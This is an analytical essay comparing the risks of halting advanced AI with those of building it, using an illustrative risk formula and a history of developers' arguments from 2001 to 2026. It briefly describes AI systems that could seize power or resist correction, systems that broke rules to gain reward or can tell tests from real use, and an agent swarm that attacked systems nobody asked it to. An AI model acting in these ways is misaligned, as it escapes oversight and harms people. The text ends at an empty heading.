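# Comparing the risks of halting advanced AI with the risks of building it oneself

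## The options and how their risks are compared

Some developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) believe the technology could end in catastrophe but build it anyway. They argue that stopping would be riskier, because others would continue with less care, and the world is safer with a careful project at the front. Critics reply that another project intensifies a race, or that it gives up a chance to stop everyone. The first full statement of the developers' argument dates from 2001, and AI companies were still making versions of it in late 2026.

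The dispute concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, and the systems that lead up to it. A frontier developer is a company or state project able to build the most capable AI systems of its day. Catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Some sources use a lower threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework from the company that makes the Claude models, also includes "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

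### Why advanced AI might cause a catastrophe

Developers train an AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they can neither fully predict nor fully control how training shapes it. A system with goals its developers did not intend is misaligned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes two ways this can happen. In goal misspecification, the developer trains the system towards an imperfect stand-in for the real aim. In one experiment, training AI systems with feedback on their answers made them better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were right, but did not make the answers more accurate. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns the wrong goal from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it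 and went to the old spot.

Neither mistake matters much in a laboratory, but the fear is that in a very capable system either could lead to a loss of control. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to shut the system down, so a very capable misaligned system would have reason to gather power and resist correction. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that such a system could harm people without being hostile to them, for instance by consuming resources they need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged, on evidence up to December 2025, that AI systems did not yet have the abilities for this. Rendall and colleagues, writing later in the year, cite AI systems that knowingly broke rules in pursuit of reward, and others that can often tell a test from real use.

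Misuse is a danger even if developers solve alignment, since a system that does what its user wants can help a user who wants to cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

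A person, company or government in charge of very capable AI could also use it to seize power or to hold power permanently. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, treats this as a separate problem from controlling the AI itself. He argues that even if engineers knew how to control a superintelligence, the world would still lack institutions to stop its owners from abusing it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes two slower risks. One is a series of disruptions that continues until societies can no longer recover. The other is a gradual transfer of power to AI systems, which competition drives forward even when each system obeys its user.

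People who build AI name much the same dangers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, listed "autonomy risks", "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power" in a January 2026 essay, Gizmodo reported. The two camps disagree about what a single developer should do about these dangers, and how much it matters who builds the system depends on the danger. A misaligned superintelligence threatens its makers along with everyone else, so it matters who builds it only because some builders are more skilled or careful than others. If the danger is a seizure of power, it matters a great deal who controls the system, and rivals are unlikely to agree on who can be trusted with it.

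### Four options

Three of the options go by the name of "not building", and each carries a different risk.

In a *halt*, everyone stops developing more advanced AI, temporarily or permanently. During a halt, the remaining danger is background risk, which comes from causes other than advanced AI, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio observes that with perfect coordination humanity would not strictly need to solve the control problem, because people everywhere could decline to run experiments that might produce an uncontrollable system. But a halt depends on many actors, so no single developer can choose it.

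*Abstention* is one developer's decision not to build while others remain free to. The remaining risk comes from what the others build. Anthropic, itself a developer, argues that abstaining could be worse than continuing. If one developer paused to put protections in place while others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Since February 2026, the company has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it declines to commit to following those recommendations alone. It does promise to abstain temporarily under certain conditions, which depend mostly on its competitors. It will delay a highly capable model if it clearly has the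 lead, for as long as the lead lasts. It will also delay if every competitor at that level can make a strong case for safety and Anthropic cannot yet match them.

How much one developer's restraint reduces the risk depends on who else keeps developing AI. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models three labs racing through the last stretch before AI surpasses human scientists. The risk level comes from a published scenario and is illustrative. With all three labs racing, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab cuts its research on new capabilities to almost nothing, its rivals slow down somewhat and the chance falls to 57%. If a common rule holds all three to the same low level, it falls to 6%. Such a rule is a very strict form of pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities, but not stopping it, so that safety work can keep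 up. The model cannot represent Anthropic's worry, however, because its three labs are equally careful and nothing is lost when one of them steps back.

*Opposition* means working for a halt or slowdown that binds others, through law, treaty or public pressure. Anyone can do it, including people who could never build a frontier system. A developer can combine it with abstention. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to do this by no longer scaling up its models and putting its effort into advocating a pause. If opposition works, the world faces the risk of a halt, and if it fails, roughly the risk of abstention, perhaps somewhat changed by the attempt.

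*Building carefully* means staying at the frontier while taking more precautions than one's rivals, in the hope of building the system that matters or leading others to adopt better practices. A careful builder can still ask for common rules. Anthropic says it will promote its industry-wide recommendations through policy advocacy and by setting an example. Companies can also agree to build carefully without agreeing to slow down. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia, joined a voluntary White House accord on superintelligence that commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan notes, does not limit how fast they develop.

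### The comparison in symbols

Six quantities are enough to set the options side by side.

- *h* is the chance that nobody builds.
- *b* is the risk of catastrophe if nobody builds.
- *r* is the risk if others build and the developer in question stays out.
- *w* is the chance that the developer's own project decides the outcome, so that events turn on its system and not on a rival's.
- *m* is the risk that its own project brings if it does decide the outcome.
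- *r′* is the risk that the others bring once the developer has entered the field.

A developer that stays out, whether it merely abstains or also opposes, faces two possibilities. Either nobody builds, or others do. The total risk is

*h·b* + (1 − *h*)·*r*.

A developer that builds also faces two possibilities, since either its own project decides the outcome or somebody else's does. The total risk is

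*w·m* + (1 − *w*)·*r′*.

Abstention and opposition share a formula but not the numbers that go into it. The whole point of opposition is to raise *h*.

The figures in this example are invented to show how these probabilities and risks interact. Suppose there is a 10% chance that nobody builds, in which case the risk is 5%. If others build, the risk is 30%. The developer's own project has a 30% chance of deciding the outcome and carries a 15% risk, and its entry doesn't change the rivals' risk. For scale, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of an AI takeover between 7%, with strong political will behind safety, and 75%, with almost no safety effort.

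The total risk from abstaining is then 0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 30% = 27.5%, and the total risk from building is 0.30 × 15% + 0.70 × 30% = 25.5%. Building a project half as dangerous as its rivals therefore lowers the total risk by two percentage points.

The gain is so small for a reason that a little algebra brings out. As long as entry leaves the others' risk unchanged, the advantage of building over abstaining is

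*w*·(*r* − *m*) − *h*·(*r* − *b*).

The first part, the reduction in risk from having a safer project in a rival's place, is 4.5 points, because the safer project decides the outcome only 30% of the time. The second part, the added risk from giving up the chance that nobody builds, is 2.5 points. Even a perfectly safe project would lower the total risk only to 21%. A project with a 22% risk would leave the world slightly worse off than abstention, even though its rivals' risk is 30%.

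| Invented case | Assumption changed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| A halt that holds | *h* = 100% | 5% |
| Abstention | none | 27.5% |
| Careful building | none | 25.5% |
| Careful building that worsens rivals | *r′* = 33% | 27.6% |
| Careful building that improves rivals | *r′* = 27% | 23.4% |
| Opposition | *h* = 18% | 25.5% |
| Opposition that backfires when it fails | *h* = 32%, *r* = 35% | 25.4% |

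Much of the disagreement over the top three rows comes from comparing careful building with different alternatives. Careful building, at 25.5%, looks reckless compared with a halt at 5% but mildly helpful compared with abstention at 27.5%, and the arithmetic is correct in both comparisons.

In this example, the total risk is most sensitive to how the developer's entry affects its rivals' risk. Because rivals decide the outcome 70% of the time, a one-point change in their risk changes the total by 0.7 points, compared with 0.3 for the developer's own risk. The benefit of building disappears if adding a competitor raises the rivals' risk from 30% to 33%, and doubles if rivals follow the careful developer's example and their risk falls to 27%.

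Competition could make AI developers more careful or less. Anthropic uses the term "race to the top" for competition that pushes companies towards safer practice. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race leaves less time for alignment, diverts resources from safety research and tempts developers to loosen restraints. A behavioural experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, gives this some support. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but also a growing private risk. The results, together with a model of the behaviour, suggested that early momentum, the opponent's conduct, fear of falling behind and taste for risk all contributed to unsafe choices. The participants were not AI companies, and their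 choices put only themselves at risk, but a rival's mere presence may well change how much risk a developer takes.

The case for opposition depends on how much it raises *h*, the chance that nobody builds. In the example, opposition beats careful building if it raises *h* from 10% to more than 18%. Failed opposition might also do harm, for instance by driving out the careful developers and leaving the rest. If it raised the others' risk to 35%, opposition would have to raise *h* above about 32% to come out ahead. That is an increase of 22 points rather than eight, which is much more to ask of a political campaign.

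### What the symbols take for granted

The building formula contains no *h* because it assumes that a developer's decision to build removes any chance that nobody builds. That is true by definition if the project runs to completion. But a developer might build for now, press for a halt and stop if one came. If that left the original 10% chance intact, the risk from careful building would be about 23.5% instead of 25.5%. If the developer's continued work makes a halt harder to reach, the lost chance should count as part of the risk of building.

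The formula also treats safety and speed as separate variables, though in practice they are likely to trade off. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes an "alignment tax", the progress a developer gives up by investing in safety testing. Suppose the careful project in the example cut its own risk from 15% to 5%, but the delay lowered its chance of deciding the outcome from 30% to 15%. The project would be three times as safe but half as likely to decide the outcome, so the total risk would rise from 25.5% to about 26.3%.

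The most important assumption is that exactly one project decides the outcome. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Vincent Conitzer (2026) considers two parties who must each choose whether to start a process in which AI systems design ever better AI systems, and contrasts two extremes. In one, the risks add up, so two such processes do twice the expected damage of one. In the other, a second process makes no difference, because either all such processes end in disaster or none do. Conitzer thinks the right model probably lies in between.

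Building is riskier than abstaining at both extremes. If the developer's 15% and the rivals' 30% were independent dangers, and the world had to survive both, the combined risk would be 1 − 0.85 × 0.70, or 40.5%, far above the 27.5% risk of abstaining. If disaster depends only on facts about the technology, care does not reduce the risk, the careful project is as dangerous as any other, and building carries a 30% risk. The argument for building works only if a safe project *displaces* a dangerous one instead of adding to it. Rendall and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this usually happens. Where developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious of them may determine the outcome, and a careful project does not remove that developer.

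### What the formula leaves out

The formula doesn't include time, so it doesn't distinguish a three-year halt from a permanent one, or a project that reaches superintelligence in 2028 from one that takes until 2040. Yet the main benefit of a halt or a slowdown may be extra time. In Gan's model, the common rule lengthens the dangerous period from 18 months to 69, and the extra months reduce risk only because safety research continues throughout; without it, they would only prolong exposure to the danger.

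The formula also leaves out the benefits of advanced AI. It treats every future without a catastrophe as equally good, whether or not it has the medicines that AI might have found. Bengio accepts that slowing down could mean forgoing great gains. But he thinks a quick doubling of life expectancy would not be worth much if it came with a risk of everybody dying or losing their freedom, so it may be worth curing cancer a bit later. That view rests on a judgement about how large the risk is, and someone who thinks it small, or who is ill now, could reasonably disagree.

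The formula counts extinction, a lasting dictatorship and a slow drift of power to machines as the same catastrophe, though few people think them equally bad. The choice of what to count can by itself determine which option looks riskier. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable, much as the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" treated defeat as worse than nuclear war. An official who thinks this way will count a rival's victory as a catastrophe under *r* but leave his own country's victory out of *m*, while a citizen of the rival country will do the reverse.

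Finally, the formula treats everyone else's decisions as a single fixed number, although the other developers are making the same calculation and responding to what they see. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down or speed up when one lab holds back, depending on how large the commercial prize is compared with what each lab stands to lose. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the bleaker conclusion that a catastrophe that strikes all players alike cancels out of each one's decision. In the formula's notation, if somebody is certain to build and every project is equally dangerous, then *h* is zero, *m*, *r* and *r′* are equal, and the risk is the same whether the developer builds or stays out. The decision then depends only on the prize, and no single developer has a reason to stop, however great the danger.

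## The argument for building, from 2001 to the AI companies of 2026

The case for building developed as a reply to Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, who wanted to stop work on certain technologies. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), published in *Wired* in April 2000, singled out genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of individual atoms) and intelligent robots. Their products might copy themselves, so the harm from a single accident or attack could keep growing. The technologies also required knowledge more than rare materials or large plants, which put them within reach of small groups. Joy thought computers would be powerful enough for intelligent robots by about 2030.

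### Joy's proposal and the first replies

Joy rejected two ways of living with these technologies. He argued that moving into space would leave most people behind, and that defensive shields would be at least as dangerous as the things they guarded against. He called relinquishment the "only realistic alternative". This meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and even some of the research that leads to them.

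His precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. Such weapons are very hard to invent but easy to copy, so a country that develops them hands a weapon to terrorists and hostile states. Treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. The example matters for AI because one builder's work raised the danger from everybody else (*r′* was larger than *r*).

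Joy admitted that enforcement would be hard. Because companies were developing the new technologies, inspectors would need access to commercial secrets on an unprecedented scale, and engineers would have to be willing to report their employers. But an arms race worried him more, because such races are hard to end. American physicists began building the atomic bomb because they feared Hitler would get one first, yet they continued after Germany surrendered. Joy attributed this mostly to momentum.

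The philosopher Max More answered within weeks, in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). More put the chance of worldwide relinquishment at "practically zero", because governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are comparatively easy to detect. He argued that partial relinquishment would be worse than none, because it would disarm only responsible people. He wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster, so they would know how to defend themselves.

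More also counted what people would lose by giving up the new technologies. Billions would go on dying of diseases that the technologies might cure, and of old age, which he called a "serial extinction of humanity". He added that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it would not be the most ethical choice for anyone who values the free pursuit of knowledge. This last claim doesn't depend on comparing risks, since someone who shares it could accept every danger on Joy's list and still want to build.

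The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose conversation in a hotel bar had first alarmed Joy, took the dangers more seriously. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that he often defended Joy against sceptics, but he disagreed with him about the remedy. He argued that abandoning whole fields would push them underground, where only "less stable, less responsible practitioners" would have the expertise. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which nanotechnologists, for instance, might agree never to build machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment.

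Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that people can manage self-replicating technology. He estimated that the damage from viruses is less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit from computers and networks, and he expected deadlier threats to provoke a stronger defence. But people learned to defend computers by living through many viruses, and extinction would leave nobody to learn from it.

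Both replies argue that giving up technology is a mistake, but neither recommends a particular project, such as founding an AI laboratory.

### Yudkowsky's argument of 2001

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) describes how to design "Friendly AI", meaning AI that is benevolent towards people and remains so as it rewrites itself. The work was published by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that Yudkowsky had co-founded and that had launched its own Friendly AI project. In the policy chapter, he starts from the dangers of technology in general and ends by recommending that people support Friendly AI projects.

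Yudkowsky begins by insisting that existential risks be compared. He warns that people who find them all equally unacceptable may pursue a slim chance of avoiding risk entirely and end up facing a larger one. In his example, one course has a 95% chance of leading to a 90% risk and a 5% chance of leading to none, while the other is certain to bring a 20% risk. The first course's overall risk is 0.95 × 90% = 85.5%, more than four times the second's, but it may feel better because only it offers a chance of complete safety. That chance would have to exceed about 78% for the first course to be safer.

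The figures are illustrative, and if the 20% risk stands for a careful AI project, they overstate the case for building by making that project certain to decide the outcome. If it has only a 30% chance of doing so, and rivals with a 90% risk decide the outcome otherwise, the total risk of building is 0.30 × 20% + 0.70 × 90% = 69%. Building is still less risky than the gamble, but its advantage falls from 65.5 percentage points to 16.5, and an attempt at a halt would need only a 23% chance of success to do as well.

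Yudkowsky then argues that humanity should face AI before other dangerous technologies, such as nanotechnology. His reason is that safe AI could help people cope with nanotechnology more than safe nanotechnology could protect them from AI. He thinks this order is right even if AI is the more dangerous of the two. In this version of the argument, the main drawback of not building AI is that people would have to face the other technologies without its help.

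Yudkowsky argued that waiting would make matters worse because computing power was growing, and in 2001 it was doubling every couple of years on a single chip. The more computing power researchers have, the less clever they need to be to build an AI, but faster computers don't give them the understanding needed to make it Friendly. Early on, only the most capable researchers could build an AI, and they are the people most likely to make it Friendly. Later, "any good hacker" might manage it, and eventually somebody might create one by accident.

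He didn't expect caution to slow a project down much. He predicted that even a team in a great hurry would spend at least ten times as many hours on the rest of the AI as on making it Friendly, so careless rivals would gain little by skipping that work. The exception was if developers had enough computing power to produce AI by directed evolution instead of designing it. Friendliness might then become the largest part of the job, and humanity might survive ten leading projects, "but not a hundred". Modern training looks closer to this exception than to the careful design he hoped for.

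Yudkowsky next argued against relinquishment, Joy's proposal that "we" give up these technologies. He replied that no such "we" exists, and that a humanity united enough to do this could more easily end world hunger. At most, he argued, the United States and many other countries might ban AI, but computing power would continue to grow, bringing AI within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then smaller factions, and finally "a lone hacker in a basement". He proposed that anyone who claimed to be able to halt the growth of computing first prove it by ridding the world of nuclear weapons.

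A failed attempt to stop AI research would also do damage. If governments outlawed the research or the public came to see it as irresponsible, the most advanced project would probably belong to a rogue state or fringe group that cared less about safety. A ban would end open discussion of Friendliness. Yudkowsky thought campaigners would be slow to notice any of this, because people who believe they can stop a technology don't plan for its arrival. He thought a campaign could do less harm by attacking reckless projects harder than careful ones, but that expecting such a campaign "verges on fantasy".

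He was also skeptical of regulation short of a ban. He thought legislators would choose rules that sounded safe, such as unbreakable commands built into the machine, and that no court could check whether a team really understood how to make its AI Friendly. He conceded that a review board could help if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, but he expected it to hamper the others.

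That left what he called selective support, which means choosing a desired technology and trying to speed it up. While a ban needs enough political power to take effect, a safe project benefits from its first supporter. The Singularity Institute was such a project, and in the chapter he recommended supporting it or working independently toward the same goal. The argument deserves extra scrutiny because it favours his own organisation, though that doesn't make it wrong.

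### Hibbard's objection

Bill Hibbard thought Yudkowsky had left out politics. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) objected above all to the idea that society could rely on the best projects having the brightest researchers. Researchers don't usually control what they invent. They work for wealthy organisations or sell to them, and a government can seize their results, as happened with research on cryptography in the 1970s.

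Hibbard expected the most powerful AI to run on "$5,000,000,000 computers" rather than the machines on researchers' desks. He thought its owners would choose its values, so a corporation's AI would pursue profit and a government's would pursue political and military power. In his view, only a strong public movement, backed by an agency with the authority to monitor AI development, could make AI protect everyone's interests.

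This is a serious objection to the claim that a careful project would be safer than its rivals, because it gives a reason to doubt that careful people would stay in control of the project. It is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky's case against bans. A national agency can restrain companies in its own country, but Hibbard does not explain in his critique how it would restrain a foreign government. Hibbard also wanted to regulate AI rather than prevent it, and Yudkowsky criticized most harshly the people who wanted to prevent it.

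### OpenAI and "someone other than Google"

By 2015 the argument had moved from a small non-profit to people who could raise a billion dollars. Google had bought DeepMind, then one of the most advanced AI companies, in 2014. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". Since it would happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", structured so that the technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. Musk replied, "Probably worth a conversation".

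The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, the organisation that came out of that conversation. It is the first exhibit to Musk's *First Amended Complaint* (2024), and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the full text. The complaint is one side's account of a bitter dispute, but the emails show how little argument Altman thought he needed. In a few sentences he goes from claiming that nobody can stop AI to proposing to build it. The only reason he gives for thinking a new laboratory would be safer than Google's is who would own the result.

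Altman did not share Yudkowsky's hostility to regulation. He promised that the new laboratory would "aggressively support" it, and according to the complaint he and Musk had begun drafting an open letter that March to urge the US government to regulate AI. In June, Altman sent Musk a fuller plan that proposed holding the letter back until the laboratory was under way. Musk answered "Agree on all", as Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* shows. Building AI and campaigning to restrain it are compatible in principle, but the founders postponed the letter for the sake of the laboratory before they had hired anybody.

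The main danger raised in these emails is a concentration of power. Musk wrote in 2016 that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news" because of the company's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017 his OpenAI colleagues Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman raised the same fear about him, writing that the structure then under discussion could give him "unilateral absolute control" over the AI they hoped to build. They added that they had founded OpenAI to avoid a dictatorship, so they should not create a structure in which he could become a dictator.

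Musk and OpenAI's other founders agreed that it would be a disaster if the wrong people owned advanced AI, but they did not agree for long on who should own it. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded a competing company, xAI, which he made a plaintiff in the lawsuit. When the case went to trial in April 2026, he testified that AI "could kill us all" (Fortune, 2026).

### Anthropic's reasons for building

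Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Their stated reason for working on the most capable models was mainly that safety research needs them, rather than that Anthropic should build them first. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety techniques also work only on large models, such as Constitutional AI, which trains an AI system partly on AI feedback based on written principles. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will require studying them.

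On this account, a developer can reduce the total risk even when *w*, its own chance of deciding the outcome, is close to zero, because other companies' risk *r′* falls if they adopt the safety methods it discovers. Its influence can also increase the risk if rivals learn how to build more powerful systems or race harder. Anthropic acknowledged this problem. It said that it generally did not publish research on improving capabilities, and that it had trained a first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 but initially kept it for safety research.

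Anthropic also described circumstances in which nobody should build advanced AI. In what it called pessimistic scenarios, the problem of making very capable AI safe is "essentially unsolvable", and Anthropic's job would be to gather the evidence and warn others. This is an unusual commitment for a developer, but it may be hard to act on because, by Anthropic's own account, a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist.

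*Core views* does not argue that stopping would be bad. Anthropic wrote that it might prefer the transition to take centuries, but that it had to prepare for the outcomes it expected and "not the ones we hope for". It expected fast progress because some of its founders had found that AI improves predictably with the amount of computation used to train it, and that amount was growing tenfold each year for the largest models. Their finding fits Hibbard's forecast of enormous machines with wealthy owners better than Yudkowsky's picture of a contest between brilliant programmers.

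The company later summarized its reasoning as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. The Hacker News user kouteiheika, who quoted the passage, was unimpressed and thought the real danger was that the rich and powerful would keep the technology for themselves.

### Amodei's case against stopping

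In his 2026 essays, Dario Amodei went further than Anthropic had in 2023, arguing that a halt would be a mistake even if people wanted one. He also changed his mind about speed over the course of the essays. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he rejected the view that training will inevitably produce AI that seizes power. He thought this view "mistakes a vague conceptual argument" for proof, and that humanity's odds were good if it acted carefully. He wanted limited rules for the time being, and stronger ones if stronger evidence of danger appeared. Before the autumn, he was writing that measures such as transparency laws and export controls on chips ["are not enough"](Amodei).

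By September, Amodei (2026) had concluded that companies must slow down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, which might advance faster than people's ability to understand and control them. The second was what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The attack did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

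He still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers of later ones. Current models show such faults, and an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, the value of a delay depends on its timing, which is nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's claim in 2001 that delay would never make safety easier.

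Amodei distinguished pacing from a halt. In September he wrote that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that safe AI is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop building if it ever stopped believing that safe AI is possible.

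None of these reasons shows that a halt is infeasible. Authoritarian states could build AI first only if the halt did not bind them, so citing that risk presupposes that the halt has failed. The benefits of AI and the prospect of building it safely are reasons not to want a halt, even if every government were willing to sign one. Amodei also wants democracies to seek as much coordination with China on safety as possible. If such coordination could slow AI development, it is harder to dismiss a halt as infeasible, though a halt would require more of everyone.

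In the November essay, Amodei also makes the boldest claim in any company's version of the argument, that Anthropic could make the overall risk lower than if the company did not exist. He argues that the risk depends on how developers build AI, unlike a throw of dice with fixed odds, and that Anthropic could reduce it by building carefully and drawing others into a race to the top. He denies that this means rushing to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. But he concedes that a company has more influence on its rivals when it is ahead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

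### The argument as four premises

With the details of each version stripped away, the argument has four premises:

1. Not building has grave costs.
2. A halt cannot be secured, and failed attempts to secure one do harm.
3. Our project would be safer than the others.
4. Our entry lowers the total risk.

The conclusion is that we should build. Few of its defenders have argued for all four.

| Version | Costs of not building | No halt possible, and trying does harm | Our project is safer | Our entry lowers total risk |
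|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil and More, 2000 | Untreated disease; for More, also ageing | Both parts | Only that responsible developers are safer | Not argued for any one project |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Facing nanotechnology without AI's help | Both parts, at length | Yes, through Friendly design | Yes, by speeding up safe projects and spreading the theory |
| Altman, 2015 | Not argued | Only that nobody can stop AI | Asserted, on grounds of ownership | Assumed to follow from being first |
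| Anthropic, 2023 | Not argued | Only that progress will probably continue | Yes, because it puts safety first | Yes, mainly through safety research |
| Amodei, 2026 | Lost benefits; authoritarian control | Asserts that a halt is infeasible | Yes, through careful building | Yes, through the race to the top |

The conclusion depends on the fourth premise, which doesn't follow from the other three. As the invented example showed, even a project half as dangerous as its rivals can raise the total risk if its entry makes them a little less careful. So a company can't show that it should exist just by showing that it is more careful than its competitors.

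The case against a halt can rest largely on either of the first two premises, that a halt would be a disaster or that nobody could secure one, so a critic who wants a halt reconsidered has to answer both. The second premise also combines two claims, that a halt is very unlikely and that trying for one is a mistake, and the companies mostly defend only the first. But a the low chance of a halt is no reason not to try for one unless trying does harm or takes effort away from something better. Yudkowsky saw this in 2001 and spent pages on the harm, which Altman's email doesn't mention.

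### What Yudkowsky gave up

Yudkowsky no longer accepts the argument. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for an international ban on developing superintelligence.

The main premise he abandoned is that a careful project would be much safer than a careless one. In 2001 he thought that making AI Friendly would take little work compared with creating it, and that the most capable teams would probably manage both. He now holds that nobody can make a superintelligence safe with anything like current methods, however good their intentions. He has also dropped his claim that campaigning for a halt does more harm than good, and now campaigns for one.

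Changing his mind about safety alone could have led him to the opposite conclusion. If the careful project's 20% risk and the 90% risk in his old example both rise to nearly 100%, building now means almost certain catastrophe. Gambling on escape, with the 5% chance he once used to illustrate wishful thinking, carries a risk of about 95%. That is still dreadful, but it is lower, so the gamble is the best option left.

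## What it costs to build later or never

The first premise, that not building does grave harm, depends mostly on how long the delay lasts, since a year's delay may do little harm and a permanent ban a great deal. Comparing either with the danger of building requires separating background risk from transition risk. Background risk, measured as a yearly chance of death or catastrophe, accumulates for as long as building is put off. Transition risk is the one-off chance that the arrival of superintelligence ends in catastrophe, and safety research can lower it beforehand. A year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers transition risk by more than it adds in background risk.

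The size of the background risk depends on whether it is measured for people alive today or for humanity as a whole. An average person alive today has about 40 years left. Humanity could last far longer, because new people replace those who die. A delay of 30 years might hardly matter to the species, but many people now living would die before it ended.

### Possible people and existing people

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) opens *Astronomical Waste* with an apparent argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10 trillion stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives.

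But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of what is possible, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom estimated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 10 million is 1% of a billion. He concluded that anyone who wants there to be as many worthwhile lives as possible should put safety far ahead of speed. This is the impersonal view, which counts the lives of possible future people as well as existing ones.

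The figure of 10 million years counts only lost time and assumes that waiting is otherwise safe. If humanity faces a background risk of 0.1% a year, each decade of delay lowers its chance of survival by about one percentage point. A one-point cut in transition risk then justifies a delay of up to about ten years, so the impersonal view still favours waiting, but for much less time.

On a person-affecting view, the only effects that count are those on people who exist or will exist anyway. In practice that means people alive today, because almost any large decision changes which children parents conceive. On this view, extinction in 2003 would have taken about 40 years of life from each of some six billion people, a harm Bostrom put in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. But he added that if medicine might soon let people live for centuries, those alive today have a strong interest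 in speed as well as safety. They must weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, and in 2003 he did not say which risk outweighed the other.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) quantifies the harm of delay, but only on the person-affecting view. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as other writers had. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the daily risk of death accumulates and the disease eventually kills them. In response to Yudkowsky and Soares's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", and he points out that 170,000 people die every day.

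His simplest model offers two choices, to launch superintelligence now or never to launch it. Without it, the average person has 40 more years, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth minus the median age. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everybody's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, or an average of 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

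(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. A 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 that people have already.

This result depends mostly on the 1,400 years, so Bostrom also tries a much smaller benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years, giving people 60 instead of 40, the break-even risk would be 33%. It would rise to 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good, and to 93% if it were ten times as good.

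### How long existing people should wait

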